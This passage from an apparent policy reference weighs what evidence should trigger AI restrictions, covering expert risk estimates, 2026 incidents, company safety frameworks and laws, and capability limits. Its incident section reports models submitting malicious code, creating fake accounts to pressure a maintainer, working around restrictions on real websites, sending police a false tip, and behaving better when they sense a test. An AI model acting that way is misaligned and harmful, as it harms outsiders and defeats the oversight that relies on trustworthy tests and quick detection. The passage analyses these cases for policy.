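| Restricted release | 24 | 100 | 15 |
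| Pause | 101 | 120 | 92 |

Restricted release is 15 units worse than monitoring alone if the true figure is 1%, but 61 units better if it is 20%. A regulator who can't narrow that range has good reason to choose restricted release. One who has money for more research should spend it on finding out whether the figure is above or below 4.75%, since learning that it is 8% instead of 16% wouldn't change the decision.

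The same range does not settle the decision if tests during a pause are worth 40 units, because the threshold for pausing then drops to 13.3%, which is inside the range. A regulator would then restrict the release if they used the researchers' median of 5%, but pause if they used the mean of 16.2%.

There is no agreed way to combine experts' estimates. The mean is correct if each respondent is equally likely to be right, but it lets a few people who answer 90% outweigh a crowd who answer 1%. Some forecasters instead convert the estimates to odds and take the geometric mean. If two experts answer 1% and 50%, the mean is 25.5%, while the odds method gives about 9%. A regulator should choose a method before seeing the answers, for the same reason that it should write down the costs first.

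### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has to summarise thousands of uncertain findings, keeps two judgements apart. Its likelihood scale gives words a numerical meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
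| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, without percentages. Authors choose a level based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Confidence here corresponds to the second standard in some American commitment laws, which sets how sure a court must be of the probability itself.

The panel's 2021 report shows why the separation is useful. The panel could not rule out seas rising by nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It had low confidence in this projection because it did not understand ice sheets well enough, but it reported the projection anyway. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know both the possible rise and the panel's low confidence in it.

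On these scales, the expert panel's estimates of 2% to 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would count as "very unlikely, low confidence". Including the confidence level is an improvement on a bare percentage, but "very unlikely" is too coarse. It covers both 9% and 0.01%, and most of the thresholds that matter for AI lie between them. For rare disasters, it is better to give the numbers with a confidence level.

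Agreement can also be misleading. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than the human researchers did. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written. Treating the models as 241 more experts would therefore count the same surveys again.

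### What AI models did in 2026

Observed behaviour can support some risk claims without a survey. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

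The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model did not attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So a model's answers about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do.

Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or they may just behave better when they detect a test, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

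In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions its models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune and the Business Times, the tip went into the spam folder, and the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

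These incidents show that current models sometimes take harmful or forbidden actions against outsiders while pursuing a task. They also count against any safety case that relies on staff noticing such actions quickly. They don't establish how often this happens in normal use, where the safeguards are on, because calculating a rate also requires the number of runs without incident. They also don't show that a model wants power, or that a failure of this kind could grow into a catastrophe.

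Small AI incidents could help us estimate the risk of large ones, as small asteroids do for large asteroids, but only if we knew how the frequency of incidents falls as their severity increases. Nobody knows that yet. The worst cases may come from the same failures as small incidents, but in more capable models, or they may require something that has not happened before. Requiring developers to report incidents in a standard form would at least begin to supply the data.

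### The same scrutiny for benefits

The best evidence for AI's benefits comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). It also released a version for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the previous ones, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or the model.

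This firmly establishes an ability, but whether that ability is a benefit is a separate claim. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the real goal is understanding, and that the race to solve famous problems harms that understanding. The success also does not carry over to medicine, because a computer can check a proof without a real-world test, whereas a drug has to be tested in patients.

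Claims about what AI has achieved in biology can quickly become harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

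The enzyme system's existence is undisputed, but people disagree about whether Claude found it independently. The claim that the system will be useful is little more than a hope, since in early October nobody knew what it did.

Economic benefits are easier to measure but have been small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. Most of the money spent on building them went on imports. These gains come from building and financing AI, and would exist for a time even if the finished data centres proved useless. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from using AI "debatable and not large".

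Jones's model, which weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction, assumed that AI would make the economy grow by 10% a year. Furman's figures neither support nor refute that assumption, just as the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute the warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to the growth forecast and the warnings. No rich country has ever grown by 10% a year for decades, so a forecast that AI will make one do so has no good reference class.

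Surveys of benefits are no more reliable than surveys of risk. In 2023, when asked about the long-run outcome of machines that surpass people at every task, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance to an "extremely good" outcome and 5% to an "extremely bad" one. Both numbers came from the same people answering the same question, so someone who dismisses the 5% as guesswork cannot rely on the 10%.

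### Grading the current claims

The table applies the jurists' five grades to the claims above and to some from earlier sections. The grading is this reference's own, and others could reasonably move several claims up or down a grade. Yaqin here has its looser courtroom meaning, not absolute certainty.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI models have taken harmful or forbidden actions on real systems during tests | Yaqin | The institute recorded one case and Anthropic admitted others, against its own interest |
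| AI can solve major open problems in mathematics | Yaqin | Computers have checked the proofs |
| Monitoring will sometimes miss such actions for weeks | Ghalabat al-zann | It has already happened at a leading developer |
| Building data centres has raised US GDP | Ghalabat al-zann | The spending is easy to observe, but its net effect is an estimate |
| By 2050 an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or cost $100 billion | Zann | Medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters |
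| The chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is above one in 1,000 | Zann | Expert medians are at least 2%, but no tested method supports them |
| Current models can get novices through the laboratory work of building a virus | Shakk | The only large trial was inconclusive and used older models |
| Claude found the enzyme system independently | Shakk | The two sides' accounts conflict |
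| The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is above 10% | Wahm | Some laboratory researchers think so, but three-quarters of the tournament's superforecasters said 1% or less |
| AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Wahm | Expert medians are 2% to 10% |
| AI has already made American workers much more productive | Wahm | Furman found no large effect |
| AI is already getting medicines to patients sooner | Wahm | Drugs found with AI have yet to prove themselves in large trials |

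The claim about one in 1,000 is the hardest to grade. The experts' medians are at least 20 times that level, which might suggest ghalabat al-zann, but the claim fails Ibn Abidin's test because the forecasters may well share a bias that no record could reveal. A quarter of the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction close to zero.

Some of these grades could change within months. A laboratory can find out what the enzyme does, and another trial with novices could use today's models. The grades for claims about a tenth of humanity will change much more slowly, because only a catastrophe would settle the matter and each year without one is only weak evidence of safety.

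## What developers and governments have treated as enough evidence

A decision about whether to restrict an AI model can show roughly how much confidence the decision-maker requires before acting. A company that adds a safeguard when it is 10% sure of a danger has a threshold of 10% or lower, and if it leaves the safeguard off at 2%, its threshold is at least 2%. Developers and governments seldom publish these probabilities, so the wording of a decision is often the best clue to how confident they were.

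### Acting on a danger that nobody has ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but "could not rule out the need" for it. This was because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

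This decision was based on a rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The rule let a model keep the older safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger level.

"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". Suppose a company considers a danger ruled out once it is 95% confident that the model lacks the ability. Under the first standard, it must add safeguards if it sees more than a 5% chance that the model has the ability. A 20% chance would therefore require safeguards under the first standard but not the second.

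Anthropic did not say how confident it would have to be to rule the ability out. At the same time, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older safeguards because that model's results "did not approach" the level of concern. Its threshold therefore lay between its levels of confidence for the two models, but it did not publish those levels.

A low threshold made sense because the safeguards had only small drawbacks. They blocked a narrow range of content, added moderate computing costs and exempted some vetted users. If using them needlessly was one-fiftieth as bad as leaving a dangerous model without them, the two-error formula gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. Anthropic also said it might return to the older safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need the new ones.

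It is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because tests only show what the model did under certain conditions, and someone else may find a way to get more out of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes test results as a "lower bound" on what a model can do. A rule that applies whenever nobody can exclude such a capability is therefore easy to trigger, and developers will have difficulty showing that a model should be exempt.

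OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It classed the system as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which required extra safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said the company could not "say for sure", but releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Fortune (2025) reported.

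The two companies' phrases sound alike but rule out different credences:

| Phrase | Credence in the danger that fits it |
|---|---|
| "More likely than not" | Above 50% |
| "Could not rule out" | Anything above some small figure |
| "No definitive evidence" | Anything short of near-certainty |

OpenAI's phrase reveals less about its threshold, because it is as consistent with 1% confidence as with 90%. OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5 the following month, and the two statements don't show whether the company had become more worried.

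Both companies still released their models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic took the bigger step of holding one back. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that researchers would use the time to develop new protections, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

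In an essay published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company will delay a release by weeks if its safeguards are lagging. It is right to set a lower bar for a short delay, which sacrifices far less than ending development. But "satisfied" is close to the continental judge's standard of personal conviction, which outsiders cannot check.

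### What the frameworks commit companies to

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force in December 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally."

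Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead. That can be true, as the earlier example of a careful developer and its rival showed. But every company can give the same reason, and if all of them do, none will pause. Anthropic partly answers this by promising to follow its recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. That promise is useful only if companies can check on one another.

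Anthropic's recommendations say that if a model could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not say how probable safety must be for the argument to count as strong. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

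The required evidence also varies with the danger. An argument that a model will not commit sabotage can be fairly simple when the risk is "merely plausible". Once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", because those systems might have manipulated the evidence.

One of the policy's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, does contain numbers. It can be reached if the pace of progress doubles. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective, the equivalent of two normal years. Anthropic must observe or expect such a doubling, but it only has to be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. That low standard for the cause is sensible for an early warning, since proving the cause could take longer than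 the next doubling.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) quantifies the severity of harm but not its probability. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates models "High" if they could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" if they could open unprecedented new ones. Without a probability, the definition leaves open how much risk of severe harm the company accepts. A complete limit would include one, such as "no more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of killing thousands of people", which others could then dispute.

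*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use in the industry.

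Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they described pausing, and it was unclear who had the final decision. An outsider could not have used such phrases to predict whether a company would pause, or to show afterwards that it should have.

The scores need careful reading because the graders worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the benchmark, and they judged whether a document contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also finished before Anthropic's rewrite. A company with a vague framework may still act cautiously, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but if it doesn't, the framework gives nobody grounds to complain.

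### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries state their limits in numbers. In American and European guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", meaning that the chance of it happening is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could cause a serious accident and divided the rate equally among them, which allowed each one per billion flight hours.

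Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing chance of dying in an accident. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. For dams, the federal Bureau of Reclamation adds up expected deaths among everyone at risk, and considers the case for making a dam safer stronger once the total exceeds 0.001 a year.

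Copying one of these limits for AI would require choosing between them, and the choice could decide whether a risk counts as acceptable. Take the developer's invented 0.095% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, and suppose the deaths are spread evenly across the world's eight billion people. Each person's risk is then about one in 8.4 million, which is within the nuclear limit. But the expected loss is 950 lives, which is 950,000 times the dam figure. A limit on each person's risk was meant for accidents near one plant, and it doesn't account for most of what makes a worldwide disaster bad.

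The usual objection to such comparisons, that aviation and nuclear power have failure data and AI does not, is partly right. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the older methods assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. But a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

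But the older industries have less direct evidence for their figures than the objection suggests. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, by the 3/n rule. If the world's 100,000 daily flights last two hours on average, airliners would take about 41 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

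Nuclear engineers used similar reasoning before any American power station had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues take as a model, divided a meltdown into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The four-step estimate for the developer's biology model has the same form. However, nobody can test how often a capable group tries to make a weapon in the way that engineers can test a pump thousands of times.

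These calculations have also been wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after readings from a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly enough. In nuclear power, American regulators have aimed for no more than one damaged core in 10,000 years of running a reactor. At least five power reactors worldwide have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000.

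It is fair to ask an AI developer what risk it would accept, but not to demand that it demonstrate a risk of one in a billion. Choosing an acceptable risk is a value judgement and needs no failure data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could choose its 0.1% limit without knowing whether any particular reactor met it. Once a developer has chosen a limit, it can report how uncertain it is about meeting it, perhaps as a broad range instead of a single figure. Jackson and colleagues describe one method for doing this.

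### What triggers a duty or a power in law

The main AI statutes mostly apply without proof of danger. Their basic duties depend on a model's size or a company's revenue, and stronger evidence matters only for later steps.

| Law | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities" | The developer must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" |
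| EU AI Act | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | The European Commission may request safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | More than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a safety framework |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" |
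| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large developer of the most advanced models | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, the developer has the burden of rebutting the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk, and must do so with "sufficiently substantiated arguments." A panel of scientists can alert the Commission when the panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. This resembles the standard for a police stop. The Commission needs stronger evidence, enough for "serious and substantiated concern," before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk.

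The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", with no separate standard of evidence. Read literally, the article oddly sets the vaguest condition for the strongest power. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect better evidence for a recall than for a filter, but the Act does not specify how much better. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

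The duty to assess risk also has a gap. The code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like OpenAI's framework, the law sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. A one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people might well be material, but a developer could argue that it is not.

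The definition of a critical safety incident is even narrower. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under this definition, the July 2026 case in which a model attacked a real software project during a test would probably not have required a report. A law meant to supply early evidence would work better if it also covered near misses, as aviation reporting does.

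California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to promise less, since "we may consider pausing" is much harder to break than "we will pause if the model passes this test." Regulators could remove that incentive by setting a minimum for what a framework must specify.

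New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That would have been a true release standard, although courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and left a disclosure law much like California's. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

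According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers. The requirement applies whether or not anyone suspects a danger, so it is the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues recommend while evidence is limited.

### Three bills in Congress

In December 2026, members of Congress were considering three proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stricter state laws.

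Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the evidence were inconclusive, the company could not release the model unless the regulator approved it anyway. The bill therefore moves the default towards restriction, as drug approval does. Its strictness would depend on what evidence of safety the regulator accepted as enough.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could still block a dangerous model, but developers would not have to meet a fixed standard before releasing a model. The default is therefore closer to release unless the government acts.

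The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Having evaluators inside companies addresses a weakness in both of the other approaches, because a regulator can hardly judge a model if the developer holds all the evidence.

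Suppose each regulator assesses the developer's biology model and puts the chance of serious danger at 50%. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would first have to decide that 50% was enough to call the model dangerous. Under the SAFE AI Act, its own evaluators might already have run better tests and revised the estimate, to a figure such as 10% or 90%. But most of that draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and developers would probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

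In his essay, Amodei asks Congress for a similar mixture: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. OpenAI has likewise asked governments for shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and says that meeting them should take priority over advancing capabilities faster. Two leading developers therefore accept that evidence could justify slowing down, but they have not agreed on what that evidence would be.

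### Utah's staged approval of an AI prescriber

A small medical pilot shows how a government can act before it has much evidence. On October 5, 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages:

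| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

At first, the state had to decide only whether the system was safe enough with a physician approving each prescription. That takes much less evidence than deciding whether it was safe enough to work alone. The early patients then supply evidence for the next decision. The system can also choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes will be minor and easy to correct.

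The stages are long enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. If the rate is one in 1,000, those chances fall to about 10% and 39%. Even a record of 500 patients without a serious mistake would be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%.

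The last stage catches errors more slowly. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, of which 2 contain a serious mistake, and the physician checks 20. The physician has about a 19% chance of finding a mistake in any given week, and would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first. That delay is acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

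A number of patients can serve as a standard of proof only if the state also sets an error rate at which the system goes back a stage, such as two serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions. Otherwise the system could gain more autonomy just by being used.

Developers could copy the method for many everyday risks of AI agents, such as wrong purchases or deleted files, where each mistake is small and people soon notice it. It is much less useful for biological weapons, because five hundred honest users reveal almost nothing about what one determined attacker could do, and the first failure could be catastrophic. Staged release can still help there if each stage depends on how strong the safeguards are and how well users are vetted, rather than on how many uses have passed without incident.

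### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry advance in stages. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI, but with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say going past each limit should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (both quoted by Downes, 2026, in a piece with the same title). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

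This would put the burden of proof on developers. It would also start from a measurement of capability, so nobody would first have to show that a particular model was dangerous. Downes calls the proposal a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if someone other than the developer decides which safeguards are sufficient. If each company decides for itself, he is right, because the company could move the limit whenever it felt ready.

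Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

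Such limits are hard to time because loss can start falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the testing group METR, uses OpenAI's data on 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old pace, OpenAI would take more than two years to reach the next limit if it were set 0.05 below the current level. At the new pace it would take less than four months, which is all the time researchers would have to prepare the evidence about safeguards.

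Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit when used alone. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for doing tasks well. A limit on loss would also be easy to game and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

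A limit based on loss can miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain how a company could cheat a limit on perplexity by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be better than none, and harder to game than a promise to write a safety case, because it at least involves a definite number. They would use it alongside other measures.

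Companies could combine them by stopping at whichever limit a model reaches first, on loss or on a broad test of capability. With the capability limit set between 127 and 149, that rule would have caught o3. It would also produce more false alarms, because either measure could stop a harmless model. Companies would still need to agree on Pachocki's milestone, since a precise limit on capability does not settle how much evidence of safety a developer should have before passing it.
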